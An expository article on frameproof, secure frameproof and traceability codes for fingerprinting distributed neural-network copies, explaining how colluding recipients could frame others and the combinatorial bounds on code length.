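# Frameproof codes and the framing of innocent recipients by holders of fingerprinted model copies

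## How copies are marked for each recipient, and how a group could implicate someone else

A frameproof code is a list of hidden serial numbers for the copies of a digital product. Its designer picks the numbers so that no group of copy holders, up to a stated size, can combine their copies into one that carries an outsider's number. Boneh and Shaw (1998) described the problem these codes address in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, a shorter version of which appeared at the Crypto conference in 1995. A seller of software, music or films marks every copy differently and records who received which. An unauthorised copy then leads back to its buyer, so buyers who know this have a reason not to leak. But two buyers can compare their copies and alter the places where they differ. The altered copy may lead to nobody, or to a third buyer who had no part in making it.

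Developers of neural networks face the same problem when they give whole networks to outside organisations. Here, the *distributor* is the party that marks the copies and reads the marks in a leaked one. A *recipient*, usually called a "user" in the coding literature, is a person or organisation that lawfully holds one marked copy.

### Where the marks sit in a model

A neural network consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers (often many millions of them) that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model without asking anybody, change it, or mix it with another copy. Developers still share the file. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ordinary case in which a model's owner sends the weights to several hosts, each of which runs a service on them, and puts different hidden marks in each host's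 copy. The stakes are higher in *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026), where an operator supplies monitoring stations with a classifier that recognises interference with satellite navigation. An attacker with a leaked copy could work out which kinds of jamming the classifier misses.

A *mark* is one hidden symbol, usually a bit. The distributor can write it into the model's weights. In one version of ZK-Trace, each bit has its own list of multipliers, one for each of 4,800 scaling parameters in the network. The distributor multiplies each parameter by its multiplier, adds the products, and reads a positive total as 1 and anything else as 0. A little extra training beforehand makes each total give the correct bit for that recipient's copy. To read these marks, the distributor needs the suspect model's weights, which a thief who only sells access over the internet will not hand over.

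The other method uses *triggers*, chosen inputs whose outputs serve as marks. The distributor might train one recipient's copy to label a certain patch of visual noise "ship" and another's to label the same patch "frog", then later submit the patch to a suspect service and check which label it returns. A classifier with ten categories offers ten possible symbols per trigger instead of two. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, regard marks in the weights as more reliable and able to hold more information, but often impractical because outsiders cannot inspect the weights. Trigger marks change what the model does, so they can harm its ordinary performance more than marks in the weights do.

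Several systems discussed later mark copies during *federated learning*, in which many organisations train a model together. Each organisation trains its copy on its own private data and sends only the updated weights to a central server, which combines the updates and returns new copies for the next round. The server is usually the distributor, since every copy passes through it.

### What two recipients can make from their copies

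A recipient's marks, taken in a fixed order, form that recipient's *codeword*, also called a fingerprint. The *codebook* lists all recipients' codewords. In the classical setting, the marks occupy the same positions in every copy and only their values vary, so a recipient with no other copy to compare against cannot tell the marks from the rest of the content.

A *coalition*, meaning a group of recipients who combine their copies, can implicate someone else more easily than a single recipient can. Anthapadmanabhan, Barg and Dumer, in *On the Fingerprinting Capacity Under the Marking Assumption*, call a position *undetectable* for a coalition when all its members have the same symbol there. The *marking assumption* is that a coalition can change only the marks on which its copies differ. A coalition's *feasible set* is the set of all words it could produce under this assumption.

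Suppose that recipient A holds 0011, recipient B holds 0101 and recipient C holds 0111.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's codeword | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B's codeword | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| What A and B can make | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| C's codeword | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's and B's codewords differ only in positions 2 and 3, so their feasible set has four members: their own codewords 0011 and 0101, the word 0001, which belongs to nobody, and 0111, which belongs to C. If they leak a copy marked 0111, a distributor who looks the word up in the codebook will accuse C.

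A and B can frame C because the codebook gives C the same symbol as A and B wherever those two agree. If the distributor had given C the codeword 1111 instead, A and B could not have produced it, because neither of them has a 1 in the first position. A frameproof code gives every recipient at least one such protecting position against every coalition up to the chosen size. *Bounds and Algorithms for Frameproof Codes and Related Combinatorial Structures* (Dalai, Della Fiore and colleagues, 2023) describes this property as a piece of information missing from all the coalition's codewords.

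The simplest way to merge copies of a neural network is *parameter averaging*, which takes the mean of each weight across the copies. People who merge networks seldom pick marks one at a time. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that averaging needs no training data and little computation, and does not damage the model's performance. They add that a single dishonest participant could obtain two copies by posing as two participants.

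Suppose a weight of +1 represents the bit 1 and a weight of −1 represents the bit 0. Averaging A's and B's copies then gives −1, 0, 0, +1. The outer two marks survive, but the middle two fall exactly on the boundary between the bits, so the distributor has to choose how to read them. If a zero weight is read as 1, the word is 0111, which implicates C, even though A and B may not know C exists. If it is read as 0, the word is 0001, which matches no one. In a real network the averages would not be exactly zero, and small chance effects of training would determine how the middle bits are read.

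### Evasion, chance matches and framing

A coalition achieves *evasion* if it leaks 0001 and none of its members is named. Whether it succeeds depends on the *accusation rule*, the procedure that turns the marks read from a leaked copy into a list of accused recipients. The coalition would escape a rule that requires an exact match, but not one that accuses whoever has the nearest codeword. The codewords of A and B each differ from 0001 in one position and C's differs in two, so the distributor would name A or B.

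A tracing scheme can fail by accusing nobody or by accusing an innocent recipient. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, count either outcome as a win for the coalition. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) treats the two separately, calling a scheme *sound* to the extent that it accuses no innocent recipients and *complete* to the extent that it accuses at least one guilty one. The distinction matters because a scheme that never accuses anyone is perfectly sound but useless. A distributor can't count on identifying more than one guilty recipient, because a coalition can always leak one member's copy unchanged, which leaves no trace of the others.

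An innocent recipient can come under suspicion by accident. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues test for two such errors: the distributor finds a match in a model that nobody stole, or examines a leaked copy and accuses the wrong participant. Four marks give very little protection against the first. If each mark read from an unrelated model is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the four marks will match the codeword of A, B or C three times in sixteen. With 128 marks, the chance of exactly matching a given recipient's codeword falls to 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>, though a rule that accepts near matches makes a false match more likely.

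*Framing* means producing a copy whose marks lead the distributor to accuse someone outside the coalition. When framing is deliberate, the coalition chooses its victim. *Randomized Frameproof Codes* (Anthapadmanabhan and Barg, 2008) describes a setting in which framing is the only possible attack. The product checks its own fingerprint against the codebook each time somebody opens it, and does not run if the fingerprint is invalid. A copy marked 0001 would not work there, so A and B need a valid codeword that belongs to somebody else.

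Coding theorists tend to rank protection against framing below the ability to identify a member of the coalition. Staddon, Stinson and Wei (2000), in *Combinatorial properties of frameproof and traceability codes*, call it a weaker form of traceability. The ranking is mathematically reasonable, since a codebook can rule out framing and still let every coalition escape identification. Recipients may see it the other way round, because framing makes an innocent organisation lose its licence or its reputation, while evasion leaves the distributor without a culprit. Once framing is known to be possible, a real leaker can also claim to have been framed, which weakens every accusation the distributor makes.

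To frame someone, a coalition mainly needs enough freedom to change marks. The victim's codeword must match the members' codewords in every position where all the members agree, and larger coalitions agree in fewer positions. Suppose each codeword has 100 bits, each chosen by a fair coin toss. Two recipients will agree in about 50 positions, and a given outsider matches all 50 with probability 2<sup>−50</sup>, roughly one in a quadrillion. Five recipients will agree in only about six positions. A given outsider matches all six with probability 1/64, so the five could frame about fifteen people among a thousand recipients.

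To frame a chosen victim, colluders usually need to know something about the victim's codeword, even if it is one they can produce. Five colluders whose codewords differ in 94 positions can make 2<sup>94</sup> different words, so they have almost no chance of producing a particular one by guessing. Papers on fingerprinting, including Anthapadmanabhan and Barg's, usually assume that recipients know how the distributor generates codebooks but not which codebook it drew. Karim and colleagues similarly assume that a framer can copy a victim's public identity mark but doesn't know the secret codeword that the distributor uses to trace the victim. Such knowledge matters less when the distributor has issued a large share of the possible words. If it had issued all sixteen four-bit words, any new word that A and B made would belong to another recipient, and they would frame that recipient even if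 they didn't mean to.

A researcher who averages copies at random and counts wrongful accusations is measuring how often innocent people are accused by accident. A low count is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the scheme would withstand a coalition that picks a target and adjusts its copy to implicate that person.

### What the marking assumption takes for granted

Anthapadmanabhan and colleagues justify the marking assumption by describing the marks as redundant digits scattered among the digits that carry the content. Changing a redundant digit does no harm, but changing a content digit permanently damages the product. When colluders compare their copies and find a digit that differs, they know it is a mark and can alter it safely. They leave the other digits alone because changing one might damage the product.

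Boneh and Shaw meant their model to cover software, documents, music and video, but it fits some of these better than others. It suits films, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. A distributor sends a film to several reviewers and embeds each letter of a reviewer's codeword in a particular scene. Reviewers who want to leak the complete film have to take each scene from one of their own copies. Anthapadmanabhan and colleagues use software as their motivating case, because blindly altering digits of a program can stop it from working. But a competent pirate can use tools that rewrite a program while preserving its behaviour, and this may change even marks that are identical in all the copies.

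For neural networks it helps to take the assumption apart, because its parts can fail separately.

One assumption behind frameproof codes is that a coalition cannot detect the marks its members share. A mark in a film or a program has a location, but in ZK-Trace it is a weighted sum over thousands of parameters. Two recipients who subtract one copy from the other therefore find many parameters that differ, none of which is a mark by itself. This makes it harder for them to set a chosen bit. But almost any change to the parameters moves many marks at once, including shared ones, so their changes are no longer confined to the marks on which their copies differ.

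The assumption also requires that colluders cannot change a shared mark without ruining the object. This seems less likely to hold for networks than for software. Karim and colleagues list further training, deleting some weights, rounding and adding noise as edits that a leaker can make while keeping the copy useful. Shared marks will survive these edits only if the distributor embedded them robustly, which only an experiment can establish.

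Another requirement is that the merged copy show one of the coalition's own values. With bits, this always holds where the copies differ, because both possible values are already present. It can fail when there are ten labels. If A's copy answers "ship" to a trigger and B's answers "frog", the merged copy may answer "truck", which may be C's label. Anthapadmanabhan and colleagues define two feasible sets to cover these cases. At positions where the colluders' copies differ, the narrow set allows only the colluders' own symbols, while the wide set allows any symbol.

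Averaging affects the two kinds of mark differently. When the distributor reads a mark as the sign of a weighted sum, averaging two copies averages the two sums, so a mark that reads 1 in both copies still reads 1. This does not hold for answers to triggers, because a network's output does not vary in proportion to its weights. Merging two copies that both answer "ship" can produce a copy that answers "frog", which violates even the wide version, and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that ordinary training methods leave the rate of such violations high. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) similarly warns that the guarantees of the classical codes do not carry over directly to images marked by neural networks, since there is room for few marks and attackers transform the picture continuously instead of choosing symbols.

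Finally, the distributor has to read the marks without error. Some codes relax this requirement. Cohen and colleagues use one that allows a coalition to blank out a fixed fraction of the marks, and the distributor can see which ones are missing. A *reading error*, a mark that reads as the wrong value, is more dangerous because it looks like any other reading. In the repaired codebook, C holds 1111 and the first position protects C from A and B, who can still make 0111. If the distributor misreads the first mark of that word as 1, the result is 1111 and the distributor accuses C, which the code rules out only when the marks are read correctly. Such errors are not rare in networks. When Karim and colleagues averaged pairs of copies, the marks that both copies should have shared came out wrong in 11 to 14 per cent of positions.

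## The frameproof code of Boneh and Shaw

In the four-mark example, changing C's codeword from 0111 to 1111 stopped A and B from framing C. A distributor with a thousand recipients cannot repair a codebook one group at a time, because a thousand recipients can form about eight trillion different groups of five. Boneh and Shaw instead looked for a general method of building codebooks in which no group up to a chosen size can frame anyone.

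Write Γ for the codebook and F(W) for the feasible set of a coalition W. Boneh and Shaw call Γ *c-frameproof* if every coalition W of at most c recipients satisfies

F(W) ∩ Γ = W,

where W on the right stands for the members' codewords. In words, a coalition may be able to make a great many words, but the only ones in the codebook are its members' own.

Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Improved upper bounds for wide-sense frameproof codes*, use an equivalent condition that is easier to work with. Every recipient outside a coalition of at most c recipients must have a protecting position, where all the coalition's members hold the same symbol and the outsider holds a different one.

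The condition holds with certainty for every coalition up to the stated size, regardless of what the colluders know or how long they compute. It does not prevent evasion, and identifying a culprit requires the longer tracing codes covered in a later section.

### Keeping the codebook secret

Boneh and Shaw remarked that framing is trivial to prevent if the distributor picks the codewords at random and keeps the codebook secret. Suppose that 1,000 recipients hold random 40-bit codewords. A coalition can't learn anything about an outsider's codeword from its own. Any word it makes therefore matches a given outsider's with probability 2<sup>−40</sup>, and the chance that it matches any outsider's is about one in a billion.

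This protection ends if the codebook leaks. Five colluders with random 40-bit words agree in only two or three positions, so with the codebook they would typically find well over a hundred recipients whose words they could copy exactly. A distributor may also have trouble keeping the codebook secret permanently, because employees who read the marks have access to it, and a court or arbitrator who wants to check an accusation will need to see at least part of it.

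Boneh and Shaw wanted codes that prevent framing even when every recipient has the codebook. With such a code, the distributor only has to hide where the marks are in the product, which the marking assumption already requires.

### One mark per recipient

The simplest such code has one position for each recipient. A recipient's codeword has a 1 in that recipient's position and a 0 everywhere else. With four recipients, the codewords are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001.

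To frame the fourth recipient, a coalition needs a 1 in the last position. Everyone else holds a 0 there, so the first three recipients cannot produce that 1 even if they all work together. The same argument protects every recipient against coalitions of any size.

The distributor can swap the meaning of 0 and 1 in any position, so the actual copies need not have such an uneven mix of 1s and 0s. The code remains frameproof because the swap does not affect where codewords agree.

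The drawback of this code is its length, because it uses one mark per recipient. A million recipients require a million hidden marks, and few products have room for that many. The distributor also has to reserve a position for each future recipient before handing out the first copy.

### Shorter codewords by composition

Boneh and Shaw shortened the codewords by using the single-1 code as an alphabet. They started with an *error-correcting code*, a list of words chosen so that any two differ in many places. Each recipient got one word from this list, and the distributor wrote each of its symbols as a block of bits containing a single 1.

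For example, with sixteen recipients, each gets a different pair of digits from 0 to 3 and a third digit equal to their sum, minus 4 if the sum is more than 3. The code writes 0 as 1000, 1 as 0100, 2 as 0010 and 3 as 0001. Each codeword then has twelve bits, four fewer than the plain code needs for sixteen recipients.

| | Digits | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First colluder | 1, 0, 1 | 0100 | 1000 | 0100 |
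| Second colluder | 0, 2, 2 | 1000 | 0010 | 0010 |
| Outsider | 1, 2, 3 | 0100 | 0010 | 0001 |

Any two of the digits determine the third, so two different recipients can share at most one digit. Here, the first colluder shares the outsider's first digit and the second colluder shares the outsider's second digit. Neither has the outsider's third digit, so in the third block both hold a 0 where the outsider holds a 1. They therefore cannot make the outsider's word.

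A third colluder would break this code. The recipient with digits 3, 0, 3 has the missing third digit, and the three could assemble the outsider's codeword block by block.

The general proof uses the same count. Suppose the outer words have L symbols and any two of them agree in fewer than L/c places. An outsider's word then agrees with each of c colluders' words in fewer than L/c blocks, so it agrees with at least one of them in fewer than L blocks in total. In at least one block, therefore, the outsider's symbol differs from every colluder's. Somewhere in that block the outsider has a 1 where every colluder has a 0, and the marking assumption prevents the coalition from changing that 0.

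It remains to find an outer code whose words agree so rarely. Boneh and Shaw use an alphabet of 2c symbols and outer words of 8c log n symbols, where n is the number of recipients. Each symbol takes 2c bits, which gives a total length of

2c × 8c log n = 16c² log n.

Choosing words at random shows that such an outer code exists and that natural logarithms are enough. Two random words agree in any given place with probability 1/(2c), so on average they agree in 4 ln n places, half the number that the proof forbids. By the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for sums of independent events, the chance that a given pair reaches the forbidden number is at most n<sup>−1.54</sup>. If the distributor draws 2,000 random words to serve 1,000 recipients, fewer than fifty pairs should agree too often. Discarding one word from each of those pairs still leaves far more than 1,000.

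For c = 5 and n = 1,000, the formula gives a length of about 2,760 bits, nearly three times that of the plain code. It gives a shorter code than the plain one only above roughly 3,200 recipients. At n = 1,000,000, it gives about 5,530 bits, compared with a million for the plain code.

The same proof works with any outer code whose words agree rarely enough, so a distributor can use a shorter code than the formula gives. For example, the distributor can assign each recipient a different polynomial of degree at most two, with arithmetic modulo 11, evaluate it at the eleven points 0 to 10, and write each value as a block of eleven bits with a single 1. Two different polynomials of this kind agree in at most two points, so five colluders can match an outsider in at most ten blocks, which leaves at least one block they cannot reproduce. There are 11³ such polynomials, so the code serves 1,331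 recipients with 121 bits.

Polynomials of degree four modulo 23, evaluated at 21 points, give 483-bit codewords for more than six million recipients. These codes also need no random search. The length given by the 16c² log n formula grows more slowly with n, but for five colluders it becomes shorter only far beyond any realistic number of recipients.

### How short a frameproof code can be

When the coalitions are large compared with the number of recipients, no binary frameproof code is shorter than the single-1 code. Shangguan, Wang and colleagues (2014) proved in *New Bounds For Frameproof Codes* that a binary c-frameproof code with fewer than c(c+1)/2 positions has at most as many codewords as positions. They also proved that only the single-1 code reaches this limit, apart from versions of it that reorder the positions or swap 0 and 1.

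Their proof counts private marks. A recipient's mark is private if every other recipient has the opposite value in that position. With three or more recipients, each position can hold a private mark for only one of them, so if every recipient has a private mark, there are no more recipients than positions.

Now suppose that a recipient has no private mark. If the recipient had at most c − j marks that none of j other recipients share, those j could bring in one more colluder for each such mark, and this coalition of at most c could frame the recipient. So the recipient must have at least c − j + 1 marks that none of the j share.

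The proof applies this to c + 1 such recipients in turn. The first contributes one value in every position. The next contributes at least c new values, the one after that at least c − 1, and so on down to 1. These new values total at least c(c+1)/2. Each position is a bit, so it has only one value left after the first recipient, and the code must have at least c(c+1)/2 positions. A shorter code can therefore contain at most c recipients without private marks. To reach the general limit, the proof removes the other recipients one at a time, each together with its private position.

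Later work raised the threshold to about c² by restating the problem in terms of sets. Zhao and Zhang pick one recipient as a reference and record the set of positions where each other recipient's word differs from the reference's. The code is c-frameproof exactly when, for every choice of reference, these sets are all different and none lies inside the union of c − 1 others. If one recipient's set did lie inside such a union, the reference and those c − 1 recipients could frame that recipient, whose word would match theirs wherever they all agreed.

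A family of sets is *r-cover-free* if none of its sets lies inside the union of r others. In 1985, Paul Erdős, Peter Frankl and Zoltán Füredi conjectured that an r-cover-free family with more sets than points must have at least (r+1)² points. Huang and Liu (2026), in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, proved a lower bound of r² + r + 2, which settled the conjecture for large r up to lower-order terms. Hu and Zhang (2026), in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, then proved the exact statement.

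Setting r = c − 1 shows that a c-frameproof code with fewer than c² positions has at most one more codeword than positions. The 2-frameproof code made up of 100, 010, 001 and 111 reaches this limit, with four codewords and three positions. A distributor with 1,000 recipients who wants protection against 32 colluders needs at least 999 marks, so the plain code is within one mark of the shortest possible.

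Soon after this threshold, a code can have fewer marks than recipients. One such code uses an affine plane, a finite geometry with q² points and q² + q lines, where each line has q points and any two lines meet at most once. Such planes exist whenever q is a power of a prime. Each point is a position in the code, and each recipient gets a different line, with 1s at its points and 0s elsewhere. If q − 1 recipients collude, their lines cover at most q − 1 of the q points on an outsider's line. At a remaining point, the colluders all have 0s and the outsider has a 1, so they cannot frame the outsider. For q = 5, the code serves 30 recipients with 25 marks and protects them against four colluders.

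The *rate* of a code is the number of bits needed to number all the recipients, divided by the length of a codeword. Zhao and Zhang showed that, for large numbers of recipients, the rate of a long c-frameproof code is at most about 2 log₂ c / c². Shangguan and colleagues showed that codes with a rate proportional to 1/c² exist. Protection against twice as many colluders therefore requires nearly four times as many marks, and Boneh and Shaw's 1995 formula already had almost the right growth.

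### More than two symbols

Under the narrow version of the feasible set, where a coalition can use only its members' own symbols, triggers with ten possible answers allow many more recipients than bits do.

A code of length ℓ over q symbols that is frameproof against c recipients can still have at most c × q<sup>⌈ℓ/c⌉</sup> codewords, where ⌈ℓ/c⌉ is ℓ/c rounded up. The positions can be divided into c groups of nearly equal size. If, for every group, some other recipient shared all of a victim's symbols in that group, those recipients, at most c of them, could assemble the victim's codeword group by group. Every recipient therefore needs a group whose symbols nobody else repeats in full. Each group can take at most q<sup>⌈ℓ/c⌉</sup> values, so at most that many recipients can have a unique value in it, and adding up the c groups gives the bound.

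Liu, Ma and Shangguan (2024), in *Near optimal constructions of frameproof codes*, found the exact factor that replaces c in this estimate when the alphabet is very large. They showed that, for any fixed length and coalition size, codes can come arbitrarily close to the best known upper bound, which answered a question open since 2003. For example, the factor is 2 for pairs of colluders when the length ℓ is even, and 1 whenever ℓ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by c. Their proof uses random choice, so it does not give the distributor a specific codebook, and they leave explicit constructions as an open problem.

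Liu and colleagues list earlier results, including one for codes with eleven symbols, eleven positions and five colluders. The maximum in that case is 11³ = 1,331 codewords, the same number obtained from the polynomials before the distributor converts their values into bits.

The limit on recipients can be much lower if a merged copy can show a symbol that none of the colluders hold. Zhao and Zhang proved that under this wide version, a code with fewer than about 0.864(c−1)² positions cannot have more codewords than positions, however many symbols it uses. With five colluders, eleven triggers and eleven possible answers, the limit falls from 1,331 recipients to 11.

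A distributor who uses ten labels per trigger to shorten the code therefore assumes that merged classifiers never give an answer that none of the original copies gave. Writing each symbol as a block of separate bits avoids the problem, since the two versions are the same for bits, but it adds back most of the length that the larger alphabet saved.

### Accepting a small chance of framing

A code that allows no exceptions must protect every outsider against all eight trillion groups of five. Anthapadmanabhan and Barg relax this requirement. Their distributor uses a secret key to draw the whole codebook at random, and the code is frameproof *with error ε* if, for every coalition of at most c recipients, the probability that the coalition can make some outsider's codeword is at most ε.

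The definition counts a failure whenever a suitable outsider exists, even if the colluders don't know who it is. Anthapadmanabhan and Barg considered counting only the cases in which the colluders produce a valid codeword. They rejected this because colluders who do not know the codebook would almost never succeed, and the distributor could make the codewords almost as short as plain serial numbers. Boneh and Shaw had noticed the same difficulty with secret codebooks.

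To construct such a code, the distributor sets each mark independently to 1 with a fixed probability p, and to 0 otherwise. For five colluders, the best value of p is a little under one in five. All five then hold a 0 in about 37 per cent of the positions, and they can frame an outsider only if the outsider also holds a 0 in all of those positions. The probability of this falls exponentially as the codewords get longer.

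Anthapadmanabhan and Barg report a rate of 0.5 for pairs of colluders, compared with 0.2075 for the best deterministic codes they cite. For five colluders, the rates are 0.1066 and 0.026. These figures are for very long codes, and the comparison can differ at practical sizes. The table gives the lengths in bits needed to protect against five colluders. The last row allows any one coalition a 1 in 1,000 chance of framing someone.

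| Code | 1,000 recipients | 1,000,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Single 1 per recipient | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Formula of Boneh and Shaw | 2,760 | 5,530 |
| Random words with every failure removed (Shangguan and colleagues) | 560 | 1,055 |
| Polynomials written as single-1 blocks | 121 | 483 |
| Random words with a small framing chance | 200 | 300 |

At a thousand recipients, the polynomial code is shorter than the randomised one and has no chance of framing an innocent recipient. At a million, the randomised code is shorter. The two rows for random words use nearly the same kind of draw, but one needs a longer code because it rules out every exception.

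The exceptions matter if the codebook becomes public. With a framing chance of 1 in 1,000, as many as eight billion of the possible groups of five could frame somebody. A coalition that forms without knowing the codebook is unlikely to be one of these groups. But recipients who have seen the codebook can search for partners with whom they could frame a chosen victim. The deterministic codes protect against this, while the definition does not.

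In Anthapadmanabhan and Barg's scheme, a copy runs only if its fingerprint is valid, so the distributor can accuse the user who was assigned the fingerprint found in a leaked copy. But the validity check has to be fast, because it happens at every use. A random codebook has no structure, so checking a fingerprint may mean searching the entire list.

Checking whether a word belongs to a code is much faster if the code is *linear*. In a binary linear code, adding two codewords position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, always gives another codeword, and a word belongs to the code exactly when it satisfies a short set of equations. Anthapadmanabhan and Barg show that random linear codes achieve the full rate of 0.5 against pairs.

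If a distributor uses a binary linear code and has assigned every codeword, any three recipients can frame a fourth. They add their codewords modulo 2. Where all three have a 0 the sum is 0, and where all three have a 1 it is 1, so the sum satisfies the marking assumption. Because the code is linear, the sum is also a codeword, and it belongs to another recipient. Many standard error-correcting codes are linear, so a distributor who uses one directly as a codebook could expose recipients to this attack.

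For larger coalitions, Anthapadmanabhan and Barg again combine two codes. They take a linear outer code over a larger alphabet and encode each symbol with a small randomised frameproof code, drawn afresh for every block. The outer code ensures that an outsider's symbol differs from all the colluders' symbols in a certain share of the blocks. To frame the outsider, the coalition would need the small code to fail in all of those blocks, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks. The check takes time that grows only as the square of the codeword's length.

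Such a check is hard to impose on someone who holds the network's weights, because that person can run the network with software that omits the check. Colluders can then leak copies carrying words that belong to no recipient.

### When the leaked word matches nobody

A frameproof code ensures that a coalition cannot make an outsider's exact codeword, but it does not prevent the coalition from making a word very close to it. Distributors of neural networks seldom insist on exact matches, since ordinary changes to a copy can alter a few marks.

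In the code with the words 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, the first two recipients differ in the first two positions and can put a 0 in both, which gives 0000. This word differs from each of the four codewords in one position, so a distributor who wants to accuse the holder of the nearest codeword can only choose at random, and will accuse an innocent recipient half the time. With 1,000 recipients, two colluders can make the all-zero word in the same way, and the distributor will accuse an innocent recipient 99.8 per cent of the time. The distributor also cannot tell from the all-zero word which pair made it, a problem that secure frameproof codes address.

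The composed codes can fail worse than this. In the twelve-bit code, the colluders with digits 1, 0, 1 and 0, 2, 2 cannot make the codeword of the outsider with digits 1, 2, 3. But they can copy the outsider's first two blocks and put only 0s in the third:

0100 0010 0000

This word differs from the outsider's codeword in one position and from each colluder's in three. No other codeword is as close to it as the outsider's, so matching the word to the nearest codeword would lead to accusing an innocent recipient, even though the code is 2-frameproof.

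In the 121-bit code, five suitably chosen colluders can match a victim in ten of the eleven blocks and leave the remaining block empty. Their word then differs from the victim's codeword in one mark and from each colluder's codeword in 17. A single reading error at the missing mark would complete the victim's codeword, and even a distributor who required an exact match would accuse the victim.

A distributor can allow for some errors by giving each outsider more protecting positions. Shangguan and colleagues define the distance from an outsider to a coalition as the number of positions where the outsider's symbol appears in none of the members' codewords. An ordinary frameproof code needs this distance to be at least 1. If it is at least 3 and there are no reading errors, the distributor can safely accuse anyone whose codeword differs from the leaked word in at most two marks. If there may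 be one reading error, the limit drops to one mark.

Quadratic polynomials modulo 13, evaluated at all thirteen points, provide a distance of 3 against five colluders with 169 bits. That would be enough to tolerate an occasional misread mark. At the error rates that Karim and colleagues found in averaged copies, however, about twenty of the 169 marks would be wrong, and a rule that tolerated so many errors could again allow the coalition to frame a recipient of its choice.

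## Secure frameproof codes and copies that two separate groups could have made

In the single-1 code for four recipients, the first and second recipients can make the word 0000, and so can the third and fourth. A distributor who finds 0000 in a leaked copy and suspects the first pair may therefore be suspecting two innocent people. The frameproof property does not prevent this, because 0000 is nobody's codeword.

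Stinson, van Trung and Wei (2000), in *Secure frameproof codes, key distribution patterns, group testing algorithms and related structures*, studied a stronger kind of code that prevents this. A code is *c-secure frameproof* if every two coalitions V and W with at most c members each and no member in common satisfy

F(V) ∩ F(W) = ∅,

where F(V) is again the feasible set of V. In words, two entirely separate groups can never make the same copy.

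With binary marks, this means that any two such groups need a *separating position*, where everyone in one group holds a 0 and everyone in the other holds a 1. Neither group can change its mark there, so their words always differ. Without a separating position, the two groups share at least one value at every position, and both can build the same word from those values. Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky (2003) point out in *Digital Fingerprinting Codes* that coding theorists had already studied these codes as *separating codes*.

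The single-1 code for three recipients, with the words 100, 010 and 001, is 2-secure frameproof. Three people cannot form two separate pairs, so one of the two groups must be a single recipient, and the frameproof property covers that case. Any two of the three can make 000. If a copy marked 000 leaks, the distributor knows that two of the three colluded, but each recipient can reply that the other two could have made it themselves.

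### The majority word

Boneh and Shaw proved that no binary codebook can avoid this difficulty, however long its codewords are. For any three recipients, we can form a word from the value that at least two of them hold at each position. The table shows such a word for the repaired codebook from the first section, in which C holds 1111.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
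| A's codeword | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B's codeword | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C's codeword | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two of the three recipients can make the majority word. Where the two agree, their shared value is the majority value, and where they differ, they can write either value. If the distributor accuses A on seeing 0111, B and C can leak that word and frame A. A rule that accuses B or C lets the other two recipients frame that person in the same way, and a rule that accuses nobody lets the coalition escape.

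The proof rules out an accusation rule that always names a guilty recipient and never an innocent one. Boneh and Shaw called a code with such a rule *totally secure*. Frameproof and secure frameproof codes can still exist, because they don't have to identify a guilty recipient. The proof also doesn't rule out accusation rules with a small chance of error, which the randomised codes in the next section make possible by using a secret codebook.

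If the codebook is fixed and public, however, the chance of error cannot be small. Barg and colleagues extend the majority argument to larger coalitions. For coalitions of five, they form a word from the majority value in each position among nine recipients. At least five of the nine hold that value, so any group of five includes someone who holds it. All 126 groups of five can therefore make the same word. Whoever the distributor names, 56 of those groups exclude that person, so a coalition can make the accusation wrong with probability at least 56/126, or four in nine.

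For pairs, the corresponding chance of accusing an innocent recipient is one in three, and a secure frameproof code achieves it. With such a code, any two pairs that could have made the leaked word share a recipient. Either all the pairs have one recipient in common, whom the distributor can safely accuse, or they are the three pairs that can be formed from three recipients. In the second case, the distributor can accuse one of the three recipients at random and will be wrong a third of the time.

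Two colluders can aim for a majority word only if they know a third recipient's codeword. Three colluders don't need the codebook, because they can take the majority of their own three copies. In *Binary fingerprinting codes*, Fernández, Egorova and Kabatiansky (2015) ask when a distributor can prove guilt, meaning that every coalition that could have made the copy includes the accused. They found that random codebooks can almost always provide such proof against pairs. Their result for larger coalitions is negative, and they use the majority attack to give the intuition. All three colluders are guilty in this attack, but each can say that the other two made the copy. As a fallback, Fernández and colleagues propose that the distributor look for a small "net of suspicious users".

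### Codes that identify a culprit

A code has the *c-identifiable parent property* if, for every word that a coalition of at most c recipients can make, all the coalitions of at most c that could have made it share a member. The distributor can then accuse that member without risk of accusing an innocent recipient. Panoui proved in *Wide-Sense Fingerprinting Codes and Honeycomb Arrays* that this property is equivalent to Boneh and Shaw's total security when both definitions give colluders the same powers. This is because a rule that is never wrong has to name someone who belongs to every possible coalition, and the distributor can name such a person whenever one exists.

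Finding the common member may require searching through a huge number of possible coalitions. A *c-traceability code* avoids this search, because the recipient whose codeword is nearest to the leaked word is always a member of the coalition. If several codewords are equally near, all their holders are members. With 1,000 recipients, the distributor compares the leaked word with 1,000 codewords.

Staddon and colleagues put the four kinds of code in order of strength. The table starts with the weakest.

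| Kind of code | Guarantee against coalitions of at most c | Example for c = 2 that lacks the guarantee in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Frameproof | No coalition can make an outsider's codeword | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 |
| Secure frameproof | No two separate coalitions can make the same word | 100, 010, 001 |
| Identifiable parent | All coalitions that could have made a word share a member | 1 0011 0011, 2 0101 0101, 3 0111 0111 |
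| Traceability | The nearest codeword belongs to a coalition member | |

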